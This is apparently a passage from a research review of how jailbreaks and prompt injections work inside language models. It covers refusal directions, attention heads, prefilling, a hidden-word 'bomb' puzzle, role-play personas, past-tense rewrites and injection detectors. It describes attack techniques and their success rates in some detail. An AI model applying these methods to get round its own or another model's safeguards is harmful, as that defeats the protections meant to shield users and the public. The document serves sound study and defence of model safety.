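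The refusal direction also exists in at least one model that reasons before answering, Qwen3-14B. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that removing the direction raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 11 to 91 percent, and adding it cut compliance with harmless ones from 94 to 1 percent. But *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) concludes that a model's written reasoning can disrupt this kind of simple steering.

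None of this shows that jailbreaks work by lowering activity along the direction. Editing the weights to set that activity to zero everywhere is a much stronger intervention than a prompt, and it has stronger effects. On the HarmBench set of harmful requests, the edit succeeded 79.2 percent of the time against Qwen 7B, compared with 28.4 percent for human-written jailbreaks.

### Seven jailbreaks and two attention heads

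Arditi and colleagues analysed the internal effects of only one attack, a machine-optimised suffix, on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. With the suffix attached, harmful requests produced about as little activity along the refusal direction as harmless ones. Random suffixes of the same length left the activity high, so length was not the cause. The eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This fits the idea that the suffix works by suppressing the direction, but the researchers did not report whether restoring the direction brought the refusals back.

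He, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of attacks in *JailbreakLens*, using seven jailbreak methods and five Llama and Vicuna models. They first trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then found which words the probes' directions made more likely. In Llama 2 7B, these included "Sorry" and "Sure". They then gave each attention head a refusal score, which measures how much more its output favoured "Sorry" than "Sure". For example, a head that adds 3 to the model's score for "Sorry" and 1 to its score for "Sure" has a refusal score of 2.

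Only a few heads had large scores. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreeing to harmless ones. The researchers then measured both heads under each jailbreak. They scaled the results so that the refusal head's normal response to harmful requests and the affirmation head's normal response to harmless ones both equal 1:

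| Prompt for Llama 2 7B | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception: a fixed template of nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM: rewording inside a task such as filling in a table | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon: a code-completion task | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzzer: mutated versions of human-written templates | 0.28 | 0.07 |
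| AutoDAN: prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| PAIR: rewriting by cooperating language models | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient: an optimised suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The results in He et al. don't support their conclusion that every method suppresses refusal components and strengthens affirmation components. PAIR and the optimised suffix left the refusal head at full strength, while GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN barely affected the affirmation head. In Vicuna 7B, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon also left the refusal head at full strength. DeepInception, which uses a fixed, readable template, comes closest to the simple account in which a jailbreak turns refusal off and agreement on.

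The method also misses early heads that act through later layers, because it counts only what a head adds directly to the output. He et al. report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between changes in the two heads and the probe's safety score for a jailbreak. Some of that correlation results from the method itself, since they chose the words for scoring heads from the probes' directions. To show that the heads matter, they would have had to change the heads' outputs and check whether the jailbreaks still worked.

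In some successful jailbreaks, the model began to refuse with an apology but then gave the harmful answer. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active during the first few words of the response and then faded. A measurement at the last token of the prompt would predict the apology but not the harmful answer.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues built their refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, and they acknowledge that it could represent something like harm or danger rather than refusal. If the model represents harm and refusal separately, a jailbreak could either make a harmful request register as harmless or prevent a refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

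Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal in the model's activations by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last template token, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers also found that models refuse much less when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggests that the decision to refuse often forms at those tokens.

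Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

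The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects more than refusal. The second is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word that refusals often contain. The refusal direction might change the model's judgement while also pushing it towards saying "No". A commenter on LessWrong objected that answering a question with "No" isn't declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name and that the direction may just elicit refusal words.

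One study found that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but that under some of them the model still represented the request as harmful. A detector built on this representation was right 75 percent of the time on requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), by contrast, found that jailbreaks substantially reduced activity along a harmfulness direction, measured at the end of the request.

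The type of jailbreak may explain the difference. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions at the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of successful attack. DAN, which tells the model to adopt an unrestricted persona, left the harmfulness direction active but suppressed the refusal direction. PAIR's rewritten requests suppressed the harmfulness direction but left the refusal direction active. CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, suppressed both.

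PAIR prompts are a problem for the claim that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing the refusal direction, because they worked while the direction was active. This agrees with the finding that the refusal head in Llama 2 7B was at full strength under PAIR. Chua and colleagues nevertheless summarise their results as showing that successful attacks suppress refusal. The DAN results fit that claim better. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) traces the same gap between recognition and refusal through individual components.

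Chua and colleagues also found that the model detects harm again while writing the harmful answer, even under attacks that hid the harm in the prompt. They measured this with new directions built from the first 32 tokens of replies. These directions would be expected to respond to harmful replies, since one of them is the average difference between harmful and harmless replies. But the result does show that information about harm is available after the attack has succeeded, when the model could in principle still stop.

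They then trained models so that harmful requests and replies would activate both directions together. Average attack success fell to less than a quarter of its original level in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the coupling may not account for the entire drop.

A low similarity between two directions is not enough to show that harm and refusal are separate. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) first found a similarity of about 0.1 and took it to mean that refusal depends on a separate feature. But many of the test prompts were harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and the model often refused them. The supposed refusal direction had partly captured those words, so Kwon withdrew the claim. When Kwon compared harmful requests with and without such words, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused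 all of them and its internal harm score hardly changed.

### More than one direction

The phrase "a single direction" was also too strong. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until removing it produced harmful answers, adding it produced refusals, and removing it on harmless requests changed little. The resulting directions had fewer side effects, lowering TruthfulQA scores by about 40 percent less than those found by averaging.

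They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A refusal cone contains every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

of perpendicular vectors $b_1$ to $b_N$, except zero. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ span a two-dimensional cone, then $0.6b_1 + 0.8b_2$ should control refusal too, while $0.6b_1 - 0.8b_2$ need not. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Directions sampled from the larger cones worked less reliably, especially in small models.

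Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Removing one leaves the other unchanged at that point, but later layers compute with the altered activation. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers, so they searched for directions that stayed unaffected at every layer when they removed the others, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose steadily as they removed more of these directions together, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original direction.

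These results show that refusal has several independent controls, but not that ordinary jailbreaks use them. The researchers trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had produced with the original refusal direction. To check that text could suppress one of the new directions, they optimised suffixes to do so, and these jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time. Prompts written by people, such as role-play prompts, may not suppress that direction.

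*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to ordinary attacks. It identifies a series of refusal directions during safety training and measures them in Llama 3 8B under prompt-based jailbreaks. Five of them were normally two to three times as active on harmful requests as on harmless ones, and the jailbreaks reduced that activity by 10 to 58 percent. The largest reduction brings a direction down to roughly its level on harmless requests, but the smallest leaves most of the signal in place. A model that could refuse when any one of several directions is active would therefore be harder to jailbreak than one that depends on a single direction.

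### Dictating how the reply begins

One strategy in Tensor Trust is to dictate the first words of the model's reply. In a stronger version, called prefilling, the attacker writes those words into the model's own turn, and the model continues from there. Anyone running an open model can do this, and in 2024 Anthropic also offered it as a feature of Claude.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) explain why this works so well in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Refusals start in predictable ways. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 percent of harmful requests. The researchers also forced such openings on base models, which have had no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of harmful requests, but to 2.1 percent when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the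 rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent.

A base model evidently already knows how to continue a refusal, so safety training can achieve nearly all of its effect by changing the first few words. To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions on 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written out. At each position in the answer, they measured how far apart the two models' predictions for the next token were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

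$$D = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the chat model gives to token $t$, and $q(t)$ is the base model's. Suppose the next token can only begin a refusal or an answer. If the chat model gives the refusal 99 percent and the base model gives it 30 percent, $D$ is about 1.14. If those probabilities are 50 and 45 percent later in the reply, $D$ is 0.005. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

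When the researchers prefilled more and more tokens of a harmful answer, attack success rose quickly from near zero to over 50 percent. They think training rarely covers this situation. People who write example replies don't start with a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written otherwise. Training on examples that switch from a harmful start to a refusal made models more resistant to prefilling, and often to optimised suffixes. The training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly even 20 to 100 tokens into a reply, and it likewise improved resistance to prefilling.

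Kwon tested the mechanism inside small models and found that starting the reply with "Sure, here is" cut refusals in Qwen2.5 1.5B from 100 to 3 percent. The model processed the request before it reached the prefix, so the prefix can't have hidden the harm in the request, and the attack must act during the reply.

To find out when attacks suppress refusal, Kwon measured the average difference between the model's activations while refusing and while under attack, then added this difference to the activations during new attacks. Adding it during the first half of a window of about 18 generated tokens restored refusal in 74 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent when it was added throughout the window and 13 percent when it was added only at the first token. A random vector of the same size had no effect. In an earlier experiment, replacing whole activations restored refusal in every case,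 but activations from harmless requests did so too, so the replacement had merely disrupted the attack.

Kwon then blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the prefix. Refusals rose from 3 to 24 percent, compared with 1 percent when Kwon removed an equal amount of attention from other parts of the prompt. In the base model, which has no trained refusals to suppress, the same block cut harmful content from 64 to 25 percent, while the control left it unchanged. The result was similar at 7 billion parameters. So the prefix works mainly because language models continue the text they are given, and safety training only weakly counteracts this tendency.

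The attack was less complete in larger models, with 24 percent of refusals surviving in Qwen2.5 7B and 15 percent in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 Medium. Kwon's results also apply only to prefilling. A player who asks the model to open its reply in a particular way puts that request in the prompt, where it can change how the model processes everything after it. Constraints on the form of a reply seem to matter when they are in the prompt. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures the refusal direction when models must answer dangerous questions with a single letter, and concludes that this format suppresses refusal.

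Information that a reply is harmful remains in the model's activations as the reply continues. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies. Probes detected harmfulness far more clearly from the activations at these tokens than from those at the latest word of the reply, and detection at these tokens became clearer as the reply went on. This is consistent with the special role that Zhao and colleagues found for template tokens. The model seems to use this information mostly where it has learned to begin a reply.

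### Injections that ask for something harmless

Many injections contain nothing that safety training would teach a model to refuse. In Tensor Trust, the attacker only wants the model to say "access granted", and Edelman and colleagues hid only harmless requests in tool output. A model that resists such an injection may ignore it and carry on with the user's task. If so, there is no refusal for the attack to suppress, and removing the refusal direction should make little difference to whether the injection succeeds.

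Other kinds of resistance look more like refusal, such as when a model tells a Tensor Trust attacker that it can't grant access. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along the different directions had much the same effect, apparently because they share a core set of features, while other features affect the style of the refusal. The refusal direction could therefore help a model refuse an injected command even if something else identifies the command as unauthorised.

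Arditi and colleagues' results also suggest that written rules can still make a model refuse after its refusal direction is removed. Llama 2 7B, edited to remove the direction, gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6 percent with its default prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, showed no such drop. Further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts did not fully explain the difference, and that the two model families may respond differently to system instructions. Llama's system prompt may also have activated some of the other refusal directions, which the edit left in place.

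A direct test would try a harmless and a harmful command in the same injection, removing the refusal direction both times. If only the harmful command succeeded more often, refusal would be a barrier independent of who gave the command. This matters for interpreting the experiments on role confusion, which used a command to upload a file of secrets. A model might reject that command because it came from a web page, or because leaking secrets looks harmful whoever asks.

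## Hidden words, role-play and past-tense requests

Researchers find the refusal direction by averaging over many requests, so it reveals little about why a particular jailbreak works. Researchers have proposed more specific causes for three human-written jailbreaks. One hides a dangerous word in a puzzle, another gives the model a character to play, and the third asks how people did something in the past.

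### A hidden word

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a puzzle prompt that partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The prompt hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asks how to make one. The model refuses when a user asks directly. Given the puzzle, it writes the word and one sentence of explanation, then declines to give detailed instructions.

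To find out why, the researchers drew attribution graphs, a method they describe in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million features. A feature is an artificial neuron that is rarely active and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as weapons. An attribution graph traces one word of the reply back to the features that contributed to it, and to the earlier features that activated those. The researchers then removed the weak contributors and grouped similar features by hand.

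The substitute does not reproduce the model exactly, so each graph contains "error nodes", which represent the difference and have no interpretation. The substitute also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing features in the real model.

For the direct request, the graph shows features for bombs combining with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal.

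The puzzle produces no such chain before the first word of the reply. Separate groups of features each extract one initial and make the matching letters more likely. Their effects add up only in the output, so the model writes "BOMB" without having represented the assembled word. It also has roughly a 10 percent chance of writing something like "BOMBO" instead, which fits this account.

Once the model had written the word, it could have read it back and refused, but the two most relevant harm features reached only about 30 and 10 percent of their activity on the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had represented a bomb and a request for instructions without connecting the two. Features for making a bomb became active only after the model had written that phrase. When the researchers switched on one of these features earlier, at the word "BOMB", the model could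 refuse immediately, though this took ten times the feature's later activity. The strength of the intervention does not explain the result, because features for bombs in general never raised the probability of a refusal above 6 percent at any strength the researchers tried.

The model then refused late for a different reason, its tendency to finish a sentence it had started. After it had written that it would explain how to make a bomb, the relevant features were at about 80 percent of normal activity, but the chance of a refusal was only about 5 percent. The model was much more likely to finish the sentence, just as models tend to continue a harmful answer that an attacker has prefilled. A few words later, almost every plausible next word continued the list of ingredients, until the model reached a comma or full stop. At the start of the next sentence, features for new sentences combined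 with the harm features to produce "However", and the model stopped helping.

The graph explains only part of this last step. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and held attention fixed, the model mostly skipped "However" and refused outright, but when they also let attention change, it kept complying. The end of a sentence therefore seems to allow a refusal mainly by changing attention, and the method does not trace such changes.

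The account led to a new prediction that if the model needs a sentence boundary to change course, a reply without punctuation should delay the refusal. Asking for a reply without punctuation made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. So the explanation passes the intervention and prediction tests, though on a very small scale. Lindsey and colleagues did not check whether the same features predict success across many attacks, or whether changing them affects this kind of jailbreak in particular.

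A single prompt also can't show how general the mechanism is. When the researchers replaced one word of the puzzle with another with the same initial, the model became very likely to refuse partway through its first sentence. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a version that spelled the hidden word out letter by letter, which the researchers expected to fall halfway between the puzzle and the direct request. The model refused, but the graph contained no features for making a bomb, and the word "make" had little weight in it. The researchers changed the request to a harmless one by replacing "make" with "detect", but the model still refused and wrongly implied that the user wanted to create explosives. It answered the same harmless question when they asked it using the initials puzzle.

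Sorting attacks by their text would group the two puzzles together, but the model handled them differently. The researchers could not find out why it refused the spelled-out version, because tracing the refusal led mostly to error nodes. They guess that this version resembles jailbreaks from the model's training. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are the successes.

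### Role-play and the default persona

Role-play, one of the strategies in Tensor Trust, becomes a jailbreak when the user asks the model to play a character who would gladly answer a harmful request. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Assistant Axis* that playing such a character moves the model away from its default persona, the helpful assistant that developers train it to be.

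The researchers tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five different system prompts spread over the answers. The researchers discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role. The vectors varied most along an axis that was much the same in all three models. Fantastical characters were at one end, and roles such as reviewer and analyst were at the other, close to the models' default behaviour.

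The researchers then defined the assistant axis as the average activation in default answers minus the average over the roles. A model's score along this axis measures how closely it resembles its usual self.

Persona prompts can lower the score sharply. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the score started far below the assistant's normal range. It fell when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for practical explanations. After enough explanations, the score returned to the normal range, and Qwen, which had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions, refused the next one about half the time.

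To test whether the score predicts harmful answers, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless opening questions, then followed each of the 2,750 openings with the same 440 harmful questions. The score during the opening correlated with the later rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The choice of character also matters, since a demon gives more harmful answers than an angel although both are about equally far from the assistant. Leaving the default persona seems to make harmful behaviour possible but does not seem to determine it.

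The researchers also changed the score directly, using 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign a persona. These prompts succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the harmful questions alone. Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced harmful answers. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so steering does not simply cause refusals.

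Constant steering also pushes a model that is already behaving normally. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which acts only when the score falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the threshold is 5 and the score is 3, the formula adds 2 units of $v$ to bring the score up to 5. If the score is 7, nothing changes. They set the threshold near the average score of normal assistant answers and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

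Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent. If 80 percent of the jailbreaks had worked before, about 32 percent would still work. The models did not get worse at following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. But the researchers chose the layers and threshold using results from these same tests, so the trade-off may look a little better than it would on new ones. The benchmarks also don't measure how well a capped model writes a fictional villain, a skill one would expect capping to weaken. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped model still accepted the role but refused to give unethical help or suggested legal alternatives.

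The axis passes the readout test and, more weakly, the test of predicting success with the request held fixed. The evidence from interventions is good but lacks an important control. Lu and colleagues compared capping along the axis with capping along the main direction of variation among the roles, which is similar to the axis and was less effective. That comparison doesn't rule out that other changes of the same size would also stop these jailbreaks. The steady benchmark scores make general disruption a less likely explanation, though a jailbreak may be easier to disrupt than a maths problem. Capping also reduced harm in a few long conversations in which a model had drifted into encouraging delusions or suicidal thoughts. This supports the idea as an account of personas but also means the axis is not specific to jailbreaks.

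*Many Are My Names* (2026) supports the link between such an axis and behaviour. It identifies individual features that, when steered, move a model between its assistant and role-play personas, changing both what it writes and its position along a similar axis. The direction is less stable across languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares other languages' persona vectors with the English one using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was 0.92 for languages with plenty of training data but 0.71 for those with little, so a cap built in English might fit the second group poorly. Lu and colleagues also did not test models trained to reason before answering.

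### Persona, scenario and instructions

A role-play prompt usually contains more than a persona. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* divides these prompts into the persona, the scenario, and the closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. The researchers wrote four prompts, with settings such as a military briefing, and tested all eight combinations of the three parts on four models.

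The persona mattered least. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. All four settings are professional, so a more extreme character might matter more. Even so, a theory of these prompts based only on how far a model has moved from its default persona would probably leave much of their effect unexplained.

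The study also measured where the prompts interfere with refusal. For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one on the same topic and recorded the average difference in activations between the two kinds. They then checked how much of that difference survived inside the role-play prompt:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

where $r$ is the difference without role-play and $\delta$ is the difference with it. If $r$ is (2, 0) and $\delta$ is (1.5, 1), $\rho$ is 0.75, so three quarters of the original signal remains.

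In jailbreaks that worked, $\rho$ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens that open the reply. When the model still refused, $\rho$ was 0.26 to 0.30 at those tokens. The model evidently still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but much less of that distinction reached the point where a refusal would begin. The comparison is weaker for three of the models because their version without role-play included a short system message that the role-play version lacked. Gemma showed the same pattern without this difference, since its template has no system role.

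Adding the missing difference back at the opening tokens restored refusal in every case at the best settings, although the researchers built and tested this repair on the same requests. A later experiment on Llama 3.1 8B used new requests. The researchers copied the outputs of three attention heads in one layer from a prompt without the scenario into a prompt with it. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points, and copying outputs from random groups of heads did not have this effect. Copying in the opposite direction raised compliance by 20.5 points, which is harder to explain as disruption.

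The intervention evidence is stronger for these results than for the persona axis, but the effects are less specific. Steering against the scenario's effect also raised refusal of harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The researchers also could not establish what the three heads detect. They suspected that the heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it, but swapping between different wordings of the same analysis instruction also changed compliance.

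*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) offers more evidence that persona and refusal are separate. It reports that in models that carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention, role-play adds a persona direction that points partly against refusal. Attack success was 79.5 percent after removing the persona direction alone, 38.0 percent after strengthening refusal alone, and 17.5 percent after doing both. But in the transformers tested, the persona direction pointed partly the same way as refusal, so the combined repair may not work in them.

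### Requests in the past tense

The third jailbreak puts a harmful request in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that many models refuse to explain how to do something harmful but will explain how people used to do it. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each. GPT-4o complied with 1 percent of the original requests, but for 88 percent of them it complied with at least one rewritten version.

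If each of twenty attempts had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 64 percent of requests would succeed at least once. But GPT-4o complied with 57 percent of requests on the first attempt, so the weakness did not depend on repetition.

Rewriting a request in the past tense also turns an order into a question and makes it less direct. To test whether the tense itself mattered, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried questions about the future. These worked 61 percent of the time on GPT-4o, so much of the effect on that model may come from changes other than tense. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they worked 5 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for past-tense questions. The researchers suggest that training data may contain more refusals of future or hypothetical requests, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent. Summaries of the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models fit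 the second idea, because the models often recognized that a request might be harmful but answered it because it was historical.

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, looked for the attention heads responsible. They collected requests that a model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and others that it refused in both tenses. For each kind, they compared the past-tense run with the present-tense run and scored every connection between components. The score is the change in a component's output multiplied by an estimate of how much each unit of change affects the result. If the output changes by 2 and each unit changes the result by 0.3, the connection scores 0.6. The highest-scoring connections form a circuit.

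The researchers kept the heads that appeared only in circuits from successful jailbreaks, which left 11 in Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison is flawed because the successful past-tense runs included the model's harmful answer, while the failed ones included a refusal. Some of these heads may therefore help write harmful answers rather than respond to tense. The two sets of runs may also differ in subject matter, because the attack works better for topics such as hacking than for harassment.

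Park and colleagues then intervened on the heads in three ways. First, they set the heads' outputs to zero. Next, they scaled each number in those outputs by a learned factor, which they had trained to make the model refuse. In the full method, they fine-tuned the model to refuse past-tense attacks while the scaling was in place and then removed the scaling, so that the model would learn to refuse without relying on these heads. They also scaled ten random heads from outside the circuits and repeated the full method with them:

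| Llama 3.1 8B | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 42% | 28.9% | 68.2 |
| Chosen heads set to zero | 29% | 34.7% | 65.2 |
| Chosen heads scaled | 13% | 66.2% | 64.3 |
| Random heads scaled | 25% | 43.3% | 67.4 |
| Full method, chosen heads | 8% | 66.8% | 68.2 |
| Full method, random heads | 5% | 89.0% | 68.2 |

The harmless requests come from a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous, so even the unchanged model refuses many of them.

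Setting the chosen heads to zero provides the clearest evidence. It cut attack success by 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for random heads, and hardly increased mistaken refusals. The scaling results are less clear, because scaling the chosen heads cut attack success by 29 points but scaling random heads still cut it by 17, presumably because training almost any heads to produce refusals makes a model refuse more. Scaling the chosen heads also raised mistaken refusals much further, and prevented only about 0.8 points of attack success for each extra point of mistaken refusals, compared with about 1.2 for random heads. In the full method, random heads stopped slightly more attacks than the chosen ones, but the model refused 89 percent of harmless requests. The choice of heads therefore matters most for keeping the final model useful.

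The evidence that the heads detect tense is only modest. A probe on the best head told past from present 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and probes on some of the others did worse than chance. After the full method, 10 of the 11 heads no longer appeared in the jailbreak circuit, yet the best head distinguished tenses even more accurately than before. Park and colleagues conclude that past tense leads the model to treat a request as a historical question and bypass its refusal. This is plausible, but they measured tense and compliance, not whether the model represented the request as historical.

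The explanation passes the intervention test and yields a repair that works, but the repair is not very specific. It also reduced the success of two attacks unrelated to tense, from 15 to 1 percent for optimised suffixes and from 30 to 15 percent for requests in formal logic. Its specificity is 0.34, which is the 34-point drop in past-tense success divided by the sum of that drop, the drops for the other two attacks and the 37.9-point rise in mistaken refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning can also repair the weakness without any knowledge of the heads. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cut the past-tense attack's success on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 74 percent to zero by making past-tense refusals 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples, though mistaken refusals rose from 3 to 22 percent.

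Park and colleagues repeated the search in three other models and found a different list of heads in each. Setting those heads to zero lowered attack success by 4 to 10 percentage points, so the approach has some support beyond Llama. But they ran the scaling comparison with random heads only on Llama, and scaling had very different effects in the other models. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered attack success from 38 to 26 percent and the MMLU score from 72.2 to 50.3, which suggests that the scaled heads do much more than respond to the past tense.

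## What injection probes detect

Probes and attention scores often distinguish prompts that contain an injection from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.9. Even with a score this high, a detector may be responding only to the presence of an instruction, or to some feature of the test data unrelated to injections, rather than to the mechanism through which the injection works.

### Five signals on the same attacks

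In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey applied five detectors to the same attacks and scored each detector separately on successful and failed attacks. They used 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. For comparison, they put 1,000 harmless texts into the same template, which gives the model a trusted task followed by external content. A language model judged each reply twice, and a further pass settled unclear cases. An attack counted as successful only if the reply materially did what the attacker wanted, which happened 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma.

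*PIShield* (2025) trains a linear classifier on the activation at the last prompt token to separate clean prompts from injected ones. The classifier detects instruction-like content in untrusted data, so it can raise false alarms when a document legitimately contains instructions.

The exposure probe has almost the same design. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed it for agents in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They label a turn positive if the latest tool output contains injected text, whether or not the agent obeys it. Gupta and Tembey trained their version on simulated agent runs from AgentDojo.

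The Jacobian lens translates an activation from the middle of a model into words the model may be about to use. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer $\ell$, it estimates how a small change in the activation at token $t$ would change the final layer:

$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

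The average covers many prompts, and $t'$ is either $t$ or a later token. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its effect on the final layer. The model's output step converts this estimate into a score for every word. Gupta and Tembey recorded how highly words such as "injection", "fake" and "fraud" ranked, and trained a classifier on those rankings.

The other two signals are Attention Tracker and a role probe. Attention Tracker measures how much selected heads shift their attention from the trusted task to the external content. The role probe is used here to score the external content's Systemness, whereas Ye and colleagues used Userness to study injections in agents.

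The table gives each detector's AUROC against the same harmless prompts:

| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role score | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
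| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and the Jacobian lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, while Attention Tracker, the role score and the exposure probe were better at detecting attacks that succeeded. In all ten comparisons, the gap was larger than its margin of error.

An overall score hides this difference. On Qwen, 40 percent of the attacks succeeded, so PIShield's overall AUROC is 0.4 × 0.637 + 0.6 × 0.898, or about 0.79. Attention Tracker's is 0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691, also about 0.79. The two detectors look equally good, even though PIShield does worse on the successful attacks, which are the ones that do damage.

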